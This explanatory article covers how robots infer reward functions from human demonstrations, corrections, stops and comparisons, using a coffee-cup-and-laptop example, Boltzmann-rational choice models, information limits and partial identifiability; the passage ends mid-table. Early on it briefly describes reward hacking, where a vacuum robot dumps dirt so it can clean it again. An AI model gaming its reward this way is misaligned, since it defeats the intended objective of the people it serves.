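# Why a few corrections, demonstrations and stops are not enough to teach a robot its reward function

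## Rewards, trajectories and the signals people give

Reward learning is the part of robotics and machine learning in which a robot works out what a person wants from what that person does. The person may show the robot the task, push its arm, choose between two motions or press the off switch. The robot uses these acts to estimate a *reward function*, a rule that gives each way of behaving a number, higher when the person would like it better. The robot can then plan for itself by searching for the behaviour with the highest number.

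Much of this work uses robot arms that share a room with people. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm might tilt the mug enough to spill the coffee, or carry it higher above the table than the person likes. In a university lecture, *Sources of human feedback*, Bajcsy reports a user study in which ten people taught an arm three preferences by hand: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and don't go over the laptop. The cup task combines these examples. An arm has to carry a cup of coffee past an open laptop and set it down on a table, and it has not been told how much the person minds a tilted cup, a long detour or hot coffee above the keyboard.

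### The reward as a weighted sum

A *trajectory*, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the sequence of positions and actions the arm goes through in one run of the task. Designers describe each trajectory by a few *features*, which are measurable properties such as the tilt of the cup, its height above the table, or the share of the path that lies over the laptop. The list of feature values for a whole run is Φ(ξ). The *weights*, written θ, contain one number per feature, and that number says how much the feature counts. The reward is the weighted sum:

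R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Losey and colleagues write the same reward moment by moment, with each feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They subtract a penalty for the force the person has to apply, because an arm that behaves well only while somebody holds it has not learned the job. In this setting the robot knows the features and can measure them, but it doesn't know what weight the person gives each one.

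In an invented example, the first feature is the share of the path that passes over the laptop, and the second is the extra length compared with the straight route. The straight route has the values (0.4, 0) and a detour has (0, 0.3). A person who worries about the laptop might have weights (−5, −2), which give the straight route a reward of −2.0 and the detour −0.6. A person in a hurry might have weights (−1, −4), which give −0.4 and −1.2. Because their weights differ, the first person prefers the detour and the second prefers the straight route.

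A designer could simply write θ down. Designers do this in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but it often goes wrong, and many papers have studied the failures. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that scores high on the written reward but misses the intended objective.

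Even without a loophole of that kind, the trade-offs are hard to set. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to specify exactly how to weigh distance from other cars against the speed limit and an early arrival. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers often spend significant effort adjusting a reward until the best behaviour under it matches the task they had in mind. No single reward is right for a household robot because, as Losey and colleagues point out, different people have different objectives, and one person's can change from day to day.

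### Five kinds of signal

A *signal* is any human act from which the robot learns about the reward. Five kinds matter most for robot arms.

- A *demonstration* is a full run of the task that the person performs or guides. In the cup task the person takes hold of the slack arm and leads it from the cabinet to the table, keeping clear of the laptop.
- A *correction* is a push or adjustment that changes part of what the robot is doing. The arm heads for the laptop, the person shoves it sideways and lets go, and the arm finishes the run by itself.
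- A *stop* ends the robot's behaviour without showing what it should have done. The cup starts to tip over the keyboard and the person hits the off button.
- A *takeover* is an interruption in which the person controls the robot for a while and then hands control back. The person steers the cup past the laptop with a joystick and leaves the last stretch to the arm.
- A *comparison* is the person's choice of the better of two trajectories. The robot shows one run that crosses the laptop and one that goes round it, and the person picks the second.

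Corrections were added to the list fairly recently. Engineers had long treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm would yield for safety and resume its old path once the person let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push for a reason, so the push is information about how the robot should do its task. If the person had to intervene, the trajectory was wrong, and so was the reward function that produced it.

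The signals also differ in what they require of people. A person only has to watch to give a comparison, but a demonstration takes skill. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and ends with behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour, assumes that it is roughly optimal for some reward function, and looks for that function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy (a rule that fixes what to do in each situation) is optimal. They gave three algorithms for choosing one. Two need the entire policy as input, while the third needs only a finite number of observed trajectories,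 which is all a robot ever gets. In every case, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. Their remedy was a rule of thumb, to prefer a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give every candidate reward function a probability.

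### Every signal as a choice

Inverse reinforcement learning in its original form cannot use shoves and button presses, because they are not expert performances of the task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a model that covers all these signals. The robot treats whatever the person did as a choice among the things they could have done, and assumes they picked a good option according to the reward they have in mind.

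To apply the model to a new kind of signal, a designer has to supply two things. The *choice set*, C, contains the options from which the person is assumed to have chosen. The *grounding*, ψ (psi), maps each option to a trajectory. The grounding is necessary because the reward applies only to trajectories: nobody can compute θ·Φ for a shove. (A spoken instruction such as "avoid the rug" fits many trajectories at once, and there the model takes the average reward over all of them.)

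The person in the model is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options with exponentially higher probability. If c is the option they chose, then

P(c | θ) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The parameter β says how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows without limit they always take the best option, and the formula turns into a set of hard constraints: R(ψ(c)) must be at least as high as R(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in the set.

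To justify the exponential, Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the robot assumes only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Many probability distributions have that property, and the one that adds no further assumptions (the maximum-entropy distribution) is the Boltzmann formula, with a larger ε corresponding to a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when the robot knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern. Milli devotes a third of her thesis to people who don't, such as those who give in to temptation.

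The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability for each candidate θ, and revises it after each signal by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ)·P(θ) / Z

Here P(θ) is the robot's belief before the signal, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot in the cup task considers only the worried person's and the hurried person's weights from the example above, and gives each a probability of 0.50. It shows the person both routes, and the person picks the detour. If the robot assumes β = 1, it expects someone with the worried weights to pick the detour 80% of the time and someone with the hurried weights to pick it 31% of the time. The probability of the worried weights therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.31), or 0.72. If the robot had assumed the person was more reliable, with β = 5, the same choice would have raised the probability to 0.98.

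When the robot receives several signals, it multiplies their likelihoods, each computed with that signal's own choice set, grounding and β. This is valid if the signals are independent given θ. With realistic numbers of features and trajectories, the exact calculation is usually infeasible, so practical systems approximate it or keep only the most probable θ.

### How demonstrations, corrections and stops fit

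For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown, and the grounding is trivial because each option is already a trajectory. When the person leads the cup round the laptop, the robot infers that this trajectory has a higher reward than nearly all others, including the straight one over the keyboard, the ones that spill and the ones that never reach the table. Nobody lists these alternatives, so the robot relies on the person to have searched through them, which is hard to do while moving a heavy arm.

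A correction is harder to turn into a trajectory. The push changes the arm's joint angles by some amount Δq at one moment t, but it does not directly specify the rest of the run. Jeon and colleagues fill in the rest with a grounding taken from earlier work on physical corrections. The new trajectory is the one closest to the robot's original among all those that have the same start and end and pass through the pushed position at time t. If closeness were measured separately at each moment, the result would be the original path with a single spike at t. The model's measure ties neighbouring moments together, so the path bends smoothly on both sides of the push. A sideways shove at the edge of the laptop thus becomes an arc that goes round the laptop and still ends at the table.

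The choice set then contains every push the person could have given, and the robot treats the arc as better than the arcs those other pushes would have produced. The robot reconstructed most of that arc itself, because the person touched the arm at only one point. A more cautious variant, which Jeon and colleagues trace to work by Jain and others in 2015, has only two options, the original trajectory and the improved one. This variant treats a correction as a comparison between two trajectories, one of which the person made.

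In the model, the choice set for a stop has two members, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the button stands for the same trajectory up to the press, after which the arm holds still until the time for the task runs out. So when the person stops the cup above the keyboard, the robot learns that the person prefers the arm frozen there, with the coffee undelivered, to the rest of the planned run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this signal in 2017 for a robot with a single action to take, and the frozen trajectory extends it to a task that unfolds over time.

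A comparison is the simplest case because the person sees both trajectories and there is no grounding to work out. For every other signal, the designer has to guess the choice set. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the guess is wrong, the robot may infer the wrong reward. Their catalogue does not include takeovers, but a takeover can naturally be read as a stop followed by a short demonstration.

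### Repeating a task and learning a reward

Even if the robot now carries the cup round the laptop every time, it may still have the wrong weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs almost as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. Such a policy is enough for a robot that will do the same job in the same place tomorrow.

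The usual reason for learning a reward, however, is to use it somewhere else. Losey and colleagues give the example of a person who pushes the arm closer to one table, after which the robot also moves closer to a second table. A robot that had only stored the altered path could not do that. But the robot will generalize correctly only if it has learned the right reward, and it can learn the wrong one from a single push. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when somebody drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture. The person could have meant any of these changes.

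Two reward functions can favour the same path in one scene and different paths in another, as the earlier numbers show. The weights reflecting worry about the laptop were (−5, −2). Weights of (−5, −3) also favour the detour, with a reward of −0.9 against −2.0 for the straight route, so watching the robot in this scene would not tell the two apart. Suppose someone then puts a large vase beside the laptop, so that the detour adds 0.8 to the path instead of 0.3. The detour still has the higher reward under the first weights, at −1.6 against −2.0, but under the second it drops to −2.4 against −2.0, and the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard.

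Jeon and colleagues ran a case study of the same problem on a simulated arm, which had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They considered 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A simulated designer supplied a reward that produced the right motion in two training scenes, which ruled out a large share of the candidates. The many that remained produced very different motions in two new scenes, some of them too close to the person. The designer then improved one trajectory and answered one comparison, after which every remaining candidate gave the correct trajectory in all four scenes. These three signals, each of a different kind, were enough, but the reward had only three features and the designer never made a mistake.

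## What one demonstration, correction or stop reveals

Suppose the robot shows the person both routes from the cup task, and the person picks the detour round the laptop. A perfectly reliable person does this only if the detour has at least as high a reward as the straight route. The straight route had the feature values (0.4, 0), for the share of the path over the laptop and the extra length, and the detour had (0, 0.3). So the robot learns that

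0.3·θ₂ ≥ 0.4·θ₁

Both weights are negative because the person dislikes both coffee above the keyboard and a long wait. The inequality therefore means that the laptop weight is at least three quarters the size of the length weight. This rules out the hurried person's weights, (−1, −4), but not (−5, −2) or (−5, −3), which led to different routes once somebody put a vase on the table.

### One comparison makes one cut

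Each candidate θ can be drawn as a point on a graph, with the laptop weight on one axis and the length weight on the other. The two routes have equal rewards along a straight line, and the person's answer rules out every point on one side of it. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. The region that remains after one answer is called a *half-space*.

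The line passes through the origin because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any preferences. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) therefore treats the weights as a point on a sphere of radius 1, which leaves n − 1 unknown numbers for a reward with n features. The length of the weight vector θ matters only if the person makes mistakes, because doubling θ in the Boltzmann formula has the same effect as doubling β. If the person does make mistakes, weights on the wrong side of the line become less probable but are not ruled out.

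On the sheet of paper, the candidates with two negative weights fill a right angle, and the person's choice of the detour leaves 53 of those 90 degrees. If the robot asked the same question again, a perfectly reliable person would give the same answer, and all 53 degrees would remain. If it instead asked about the scene with the vase, where the detour adds 0.8 to the path, the line would run at a different angle, between (−5, −2) and (−5, −3). Either choice would then leave about 27 degrees.

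Now add a third feature, the tilt of the cup, and suppose that the cup stays upright on both routes. The difference in tilt is zero, so the tilt weight drops out of the inequality and could have any value. A less reliable person's answer would be no more helpful, because the same tilt term appears in the numerator of the Boltzmann formula and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The robot can learn nothing directly about a feature that is the same in every option.

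In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) write every signal from a perfectly reliable person as one or more inequalities of the form θ·(Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0. A comparison, a correction and a stop each give one such inequality in their model. For corrections, they use the cautious variant with two options.

A push can also produce a cut without the robot reconstructing the corrected trajectory. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) ignores how hard the person pushes and assumes only that a small change in the direction of the push would improve the motion. This assumption gives a linear inequality in θ, whose coefficients the robot can compute from the push and its current trajectory. Because that trajectory is the best one under the robot's current guess of the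 weights, the boundary of the cut always passes through the guess. A push in another direction rotates the boundary about that point and so rules out a different set of weights. (The boundary need not pass through the origin, because the paper's formula includes a term with a fixed weight, which sets the scale.) *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses the name "hypothesis space cutting" for a method of this kind, in which each directional correction trims the set of weights that remain possible.

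### One demonstration makes many

When the person leads the cup round the laptop by hand, each other route they could have shown gives one inequality that the true weights must satisfy. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a wedge in two dimensions and a cone with flat sides in three or more.

Ng and Russell had already described the rewards that fit a complete policy in this way, with an inequality for each alternative action in each situation. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Brown and Niekum, applies the result to a demonstration by keeping only the inequalities for situations the demonstrator passed through. A demonstration that passes the laptop, the vase and the table edge therefore gives more inequalities than one across an empty table. Many of them are redundant, though. If the detour beats a path over the corner of the laptop, it often must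 also beat a path over the middle.

Larian and colleagues compared equal numbers of each signal in a small simulated gridworld, where a robot moves between square cells and the reward depends on two features. They drew random signals of each kind and measured what share of the possible weights remained consistent with them, repeating this 100 times. A single demonstration left a narrow wedge around the true weights, while a single comparison left a wide one. With five signals of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. However, the simulated teacher always knew the best action, which favours demonstrations because they take skill to give on a real robot arm.

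Stops came last because the frozen trajectory never leaves the planned path, so the frozen and planned trajectories can differ only in features along that path. Larian and colleagues prove this as a lemma. If the person stops the cup above the keyboard, the robot learns nothing about the vase on the far side of the table, where the arm was never going to go.

### The rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences between demonstrations, corrections and stops with a gridworld in which a robot has to get from start to goal with a rug in the way. The reward has three features: going on the rug, getting the rug dirty, and reaching the goal. Every possible reward is a point on a sphere, and each signal rules out part of the sphere. Conference reviewers found the paper's drawing of this hard to follow, and one wanted to see the calculation behind it. A simplified version with invented numbers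 gives the same pattern.

Suppose only four paths exist, each described by three features in the order rug, dirt, goal. The path round the rug has the values (0, 0, 1), and the path straight across it has (1, 0, 1). A path that clips the corner and leaves mud there has (0, 1, 1), and a path that never reaches the goal has (0, 0, 0). The person is perfectly reliable, and the robot initially considers every part of the sphere equally likely.

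In a comparison, the robot shows one path round the rug and one across it, and the person picks the path round it. The two differ only in the rug feature, so the robot can rule out a positive rug weight, which eliminates half of the sphere of possible weights. Both paths reach the goal and neither leaves mud, so the robot learns nothing about the goal or dirt weights.

In a demonstration, the person leads the robot round the rug, and the robot compares this path with all three alternatives. It rules out a positive rug weight because the person didn't cross the rug, a positive dirt weight because they didn't clip the corner, and a negative goal weight because they didn't wander off. This leaves only an eighth of the sphere of possible weights.

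To give a correction, the person pushes the robot aside as it sets off across the rug, so that its path bends round the rug. The robot again rules out positive weights for the rug and the dirt, which leaves a quarter of the sphere, but this time it learns nothing about the goal. The grounding of a correction keeps both ends of the path fixed, so every push in the choice set leads to a path that ends at the goal, and none could show that the person cares about reaching it. Similarly, in the cup task, the robot can learn from a sideways shove that the person wants the coffee away from the laptop, but not that they want it delivered.

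In the stop example, the person presses the button just before the robot reaches the rug. The frozen path has the values (0, 0, 0) and the planned path has (1, 0, 1), so the robot infers that the rug weight and the goal weight add up to zero or less. This leaves half of the sphere, as the comparison did, but the cut is slanted. That half includes people who hate having the rug walked on and people who rather like it but badly want the robot to stay away from the goal.

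The slant is useful once the robot has also seen the demonstration, from which it learns the sign of each weight but not how the weights compare in size. From the stop, the robot learns that the person would rather give up the goal than have it cross the rug, which halves the eighth of the sphere left after the demonstration.

### Counting in bits

Information theory provides a common unit for these cuts. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The uncertainty in a belief, also called its entropy, is

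H = −Σ p·log₂ p

where the sum runs over the candidates and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit of uncertainty and four give 2 bits. The information in a signal is the amount by which it lowers the uncertainty, averaged over everything the person might have done.

If the person chooses among k options, that average is at most log₂ k bits, because the robot learns only which option the person chose. A comparison between two options therefore carries at most 1 bit, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) points out. The same limit applies to one decision to stop the robot or let it continue. Identifying one of the 1,371 candidate rewards in the robot-arm case study would take 10.4 bits, or about eleven yes-or-no answers even if each answer halved the remaining candidates. Three signals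 were enough there because one was a whole reward function written by the designer, and because the robot only needed to narrow the candidates to a set that all gave the right motion.

A single outcome can reveal more than the average. The demonstration in the rug example cut the sphere to an eighth, which is 3 bits, although a choice among four paths gives at most 2 bits on average. Going round the rug was the least likely of the four choices under the robot's initial belief, and any other choice would have removed less of the sphere. The average over all four is just under 2 bits.

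In practice most signals fall well short of the limit. The average information in an answer is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

The first term is how unsure the robot is of what the person will do before it asks. The second is how unsure it would still be if it already knew the weights, which measures the person's own unpredictability. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that information is highest when the robot cannot predict the answer overall but could predict it confidently given any one candidate reward. Robots can use this formula to choose their questions, and it also explains why signals that nobody chose carefully often provide so little information.

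One reason is that people's choices can be too predictable. If one trajectory spills the coffee and the other doesn't, nearly every candidate reward favours the second, so the robot knows the answer in advance and the first term is close to zero. For the same reason, Bıyık and colleagues expect the gain per question to shrink as the robot learns. In a simulated maze with lava, Larian and colleagues also found that many comparisons were uninformative, because random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, which mattered most to the reward. Stops tended to come just as the robot was about to enter the lava. When the robot sampled its signals at random, it did better with stops than with comparisons, although a stop and a comparison each give one cut.

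The other reason is noise. When the robot shows two identical trajectories, it can't predict the answer at all, so the first term is a full bit. But the person chooses at random, so the second term is also a full bit and the robot learns nothing. When the person's choices are neither random nor perfectly reliable, how much the robot learns depends on β. In the earlier example with one worried and one hurried candidate, the robot began with 1 bit of uncertainty. The person's choice of the detour lowered it to 0.85 bits if the robot assumed β = 1, and to 0.13 bits if it assumed β = 5.

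*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a robot can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, as long as it has the right model of the irrationality. Two people with different rewards may act identically when both plan perfectly, but a systematic bias, such as looking only a short way ahead, can make them act differently. Random mistakes do not help in this way.

A demonstration has a much higher limit because the person chooses from so many options. If the arm takes ten steps and can go in any of eight directions at each, there are about a billion possible paths, which puts the limit at 30 bits. The actual yield is far lower, since most of those paths are bad under every plausible reward and so were already very unlikely, but it can still be well above 1 bit. Jeon and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison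 in each of ten rounds, and picked the one expected to leave fewer candidates. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

A designer can also raise the limit for a stop by having the robot count more options the person could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who pressed the off button could have pushed the arm instead, so the choice of signal is also evidence. With three options (stop, push or do nothing), the limit rises from 1 bit to 1.58, but the robot has to assume that the person considered pushing.

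### A push with two explanations

In the following example of one correction, the robot now uses two features, the cup's distance from the laptop and its height above the table. The first scores higher when the cup is farther from the laptop, and the second scores higher when the cup is closer to the table. The robot considers four weight vectors. Under (0, 0) the person cares about neither feature, under (1, 0) only about the laptop, under (0, 1) only about the height, and under (1, 1) about both. Each has a probability of 0.25, so the uncertainty is 2 bits.

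The person pushes the arm sideways and down. The push improves the laptop feature by 0.4 and the height feature by 0.3, and it costs the person effort worth 0.1. The robot treats this as a choice between pushing and not pushing, with β = 5:

P(push | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5·(0.4·θ₁ + 0.3·θ₂ − 0.1)))

For (1, 0), the inner bracket is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.82. The table shows 0.38, 0.73 and 0.95 for the other three candidates. The four probabilities add up to 2.88. Because the candidates started out equally likely, dividing each probability by 2.88 gives the new belief.

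| Weights (laptop, height) | Probability of the first push | Belief after the first push | Belief after the same push again | Belief after a laptop-only push instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Uncertainty in bits | | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.75 |

After the first push, the robot thinks it unlikely that the person cares about neither feature. But it can barely tell which one they care about, giving "only the laptop" a probability of 0.28 and "only the height" 0.25. The push reduced the robot's uncertainty by 0.07 bits, while a choice between two options can reduce it by at most 1 bit.

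The uncertainty falls so little because the push was likely under three of the four candidates, and its overall probability was 0.72. If the person had left the arm alone, the robot's probabilities for the four candidates would have shifted to 0.56, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.04, in the order of the table, and the uncertainty would have dropped to 1.58 bits. On average, seeing whether the person pushes the arm reduces the uncertainty by 0.17 bits.

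Suppose the person pushes a second time. If they repeat the first push exactly, the robot becomes more certain that they care about something, but "only the laptop" is still 1.25 times as likely as "only the height". If the second push instead improves the laptop feature by 0.4 and leaves the height unchanged, again at an effort of 0.1, the ratio rises to 2.4. The probability that the laptop matters at all is then 0.78, compared with 0.70 after the repeated push.

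The total uncertainty is almost the same in the two cases, at 1.75 and 1.79 bits. The laptop-only push mainly helps separate the competing explanations. It does not establish whether the height matters, and the probability that it does falls from 0.58 to 0.57 because the laptop alone now better explains both pushes.

The contrast is starker with a perfectly reliable person. The first push rules out only (0, 0), and repeating it rules out nothing more. The laptop-only push also rules out (0, 1), leaving the two candidates under which the laptop matters. At β = 5, repeating the first push helps only because the first one might have been a mistake.

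It is hard to push a real robot arm in a way that changes only one feature. Ngui and colleagues avoid this problem by having the person move the objects while the robot replays the same motion, so that only the object that moved can explain an edit. In their test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the models trained on corrections to the arm distinguished the laptop from the cup, and all of them assigned a high penalty to the area around both. When the models were trained on edits that moved the laptop away, one learned something close to the right feature. The researchers generated the corrections and edits themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users would make edits that separate the possible explanations as cleanly.

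## What more signals of the same kind cannot settle

Suppose the robot shows the person the straight route and the detour ten thousand times and asks each time which is better. The person makes occasional mistakes (β = 1) and picks the detour in 80% of the rounds. After a few answers the robot has only a rough idea of that percentage. After ten thousand the percentage is nearly exact, and the robot can use the Boltzmann formula to work out how much better the detour is for this person:

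0.3·θ₂ − 0.4·θ₁ = 1.4

The worried person's weights, (−5, −2), satisfy this equation. So do (−8, −6), which describe someone who minds both the laptop and the delay more, and (−3.5, 0), which describe someone who doesn't mind a long detour. Another ten thousand answers about the same scene would not help the robot tell them apart. But in the scene with the vase, where the detour is longer, the first person picks the detour 60% of the time, the second 17% and the third 80%. The robot can distinguish them by asking about that scene often enough.

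In the first scene the robot faces *partial identifiability*, which means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. This differs from a shortage of data, which more of the same data would fix. When two reward functions give every possible answer the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's probabilities for both functions by the same number after each answer, so their ratio stays where the designer set it at the start.

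### A reward of zero fits every demonstration

The oldest example is a reward of zero for everything. No behaviour then scores higher than any other, so every behaviour is optimal and any demonstration fits. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a second example, which assigns any positive reward to the action the person chose in each situation and zero to every other action. The person's behaviour is then the only optimal one, but this reward only copies that behaviour, so it doesn't help in a situation that nobody has demonstrated.

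A robot can rule out the zero reward with a slightly stronger assumption about people. If it assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time, a single action that the person never takes rules out the zero reward, because every action is optimal under that reward. If it instead assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, it can rule out the zero reward because someone with that reward would pick the detour half the time, and this person picks it 80% of the time. Many other wrong rewards remain possible under both assumptions.

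### Three changes that can go unnoticed

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which ambiguities about a reward remain even with unlimited data. It treats each kind of signal as a function f that turns a reward into data, namely everything the robot would observe if it watched a person with that reward forever. Two rewards that produce the same data, f(R₁) = f(R₂), belong to the same group. The robot can find out which group contains the true reward, but never which member of the group it is. The paper describes the groups by listing the changes a designer could make to a reward without moving it to another group.

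Their rewards are more general than a weighted sum of features. Each step has its own reward R(s, a, s′), where s and s′ are the situations before and after the step and a is the action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In the following version of the cup task, γ is 0.9 and each route takes two steps.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
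|---|---|---|
| Cabinet to above the laptop | −2 | 2.5 |
| Above the laptop to the table | 10 | 5 |
| Cabinet to the clear side | −1 | −1 |
| Clear side to the table | 10 | 10 |
| Whole run over the laptop | −2 + 0.9·10 = 7 | 2.5 + 0.9·5 = 7 |
| Whole run round the laptop | −1 + 0.9·10 = 8 | −1 + 0.9·10 = 8 |

The last column is the result of *potential shaping*. The designer picks a number Φ(s), the potential, for each situation and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. Here the potential is 5 above the laptop and 0 everywhere else. The step towards the laptop gains 0.9·5 = 4.5. The step away from it loses 5, which is also 4.5 when discounted to the start of the run, so the totals don't change. But the reward for moving the cup above the laptop is now 2.5 instead of −2.

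*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the −2 for passing above the laptop is an average of two outcomes. The coffee spills 10% of the time, for a reward of −20, and stays in the cup 90% of the time, for a reward of 0. Rewards of +7 for a spill and −3 for no spill have the same average, since 0.1·7 − 0.9·3 = −2. The person demonstrating the task chooses the route but not whether the coffee spills, so their choice depends only on the average.

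*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the designer doubles everything in the table, the two runs score 14 and 16, and the detour is still better.

### What each signal leaves undecided

Skalse and colleagues proved which of these changes each kind of signal cannot reveal, even with unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes.

| Signal | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Positive scaling |
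|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Undetected | Undetected | Detected |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole runs | Undetected if the potential is the same at every starting point | Detected | Detected |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of parts of runs | Detected | Detected | Detected |

Optimal demonstrations leave the most undecided. From them, the robot cannot detect the three changes in the table or any other change to the reward function that leaves the same actions optimal. For example, the person would take the detour whether the penalty for passing above the laptop was −2 or −200. The robot also learns very little about places the person never goes.

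A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, and the robot learns from how often they happen. In this version of the task the detour is better by 1, so with β = 1 the person takes it 73% of the time. If the designer doubles every reward, that rises to 88%. The robot can therefore recover the scale of the rewards, but only if it knows β.

When a person compares whole runs, they see the outcome as well as the route. Their choice between a run that spilled and one that didn't distinguishes a reward of −20 for a spill from a reward of +7. Potential shaping is harder to detect, because if every run starts at the cabinet, it changes all the totals by the same amount.

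To catch it, the robot can show only the first step of each route. Under the original reward, moving above the laptop costs 2 and moving to the clear side costs 1, so the person prefers the laptop step 27% of the time. Under the shaped reward they would prefer it 97% of the time. In principle the robot can even read off the reward of a single step by asking whether the person would rather have that step or nothing at all. If they choose the step with probability P, its reward is

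R = (1/β)·ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1 and P = 0.12, this gives −2. However, the person has to judge the step only by its own reward and ignore where it leaves the cup, which is an unnatural thing to ask when the coffee is above a keyboard. Skalse and colleagues also warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on the robot seeing every pair many times.

A person who never makes mistakes gives less informative comparisons than one who sometimes does. The robot learns the order of the trajectories but not the size of the gaps in reward between them. It therefore cannot detect positive scaling of the rewards or, in some environments, changes that stretch some gaps more than others.

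When Larian and colleagues compared small, equal numbers of signals, demonstrations narrowed down the weights more than comparisons did. The table shows that with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person, comparisons of whole runs instead rule out more rewards than demonstrations do. These comparisons detect every change in the reward that demonstrations detect, so adding demonstrations would not rule out any more rewards in that environment.

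Skalse and colleagues did not analyse corrections or stops, but Jeon and colleagues model both as choices between whole runs, one of which is changed by a push or frozen by the off button. Under that model, a robot that learns only from corrections and stops cannot rule out any reward function that comparisons of all possible whole runs could not rule out.

A robot whose reward depends on a short list of features has fewer candidate rewards to tell apart. If the only features are the share of the path over the laptop and the extra length, no choice of weights gives +7 for a spill. Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of restriction can only reduce the ambiguity. But the designer has then ruled out the strange rewards by assumption, and the robot hasn't learned from anyone that they are wrong.

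### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Often the robot doesn't need to know which member of the group is right. If every remaining reward leads to the same behaviour, it can pick any of them. Skalse and colleagues call this *ambiguity tolerance*. If g is whatever the robot wants to compute from the reward, such as the best route, then g tolerates the ambiguity of a signal f when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

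All four signals in the table pass this test for finding the best behaviour as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. The shaped reward for the cup task gives the robot points for approaching the laptop, but the robot still takes the detour.

Even perfectly reliable comparisons can fail to show which action a person would prefer when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person ranks a quick delivery above a slow one and a slow one above a spill. The straight route is quick but spills 10% of the time, while the detour is slow but never spills. If the rewards are 10, 8 and 0, the straight route averages 9 and beats the detour's 8. If they are 10, 9.5 and 0, the detour wins. The ranking is the same in both cases, so no number of comparisons between these outcomes would reveal which route the person wants.

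The bigger danger comes when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose the two rewards that differ only in how they treat a spill both subtract 1 for going round the laptop. The delivery is worth the same on either route, so we can leave it out.

| | Spill −20, no spill 0 | Spill +7, no spill −3 |
|---|---|---|
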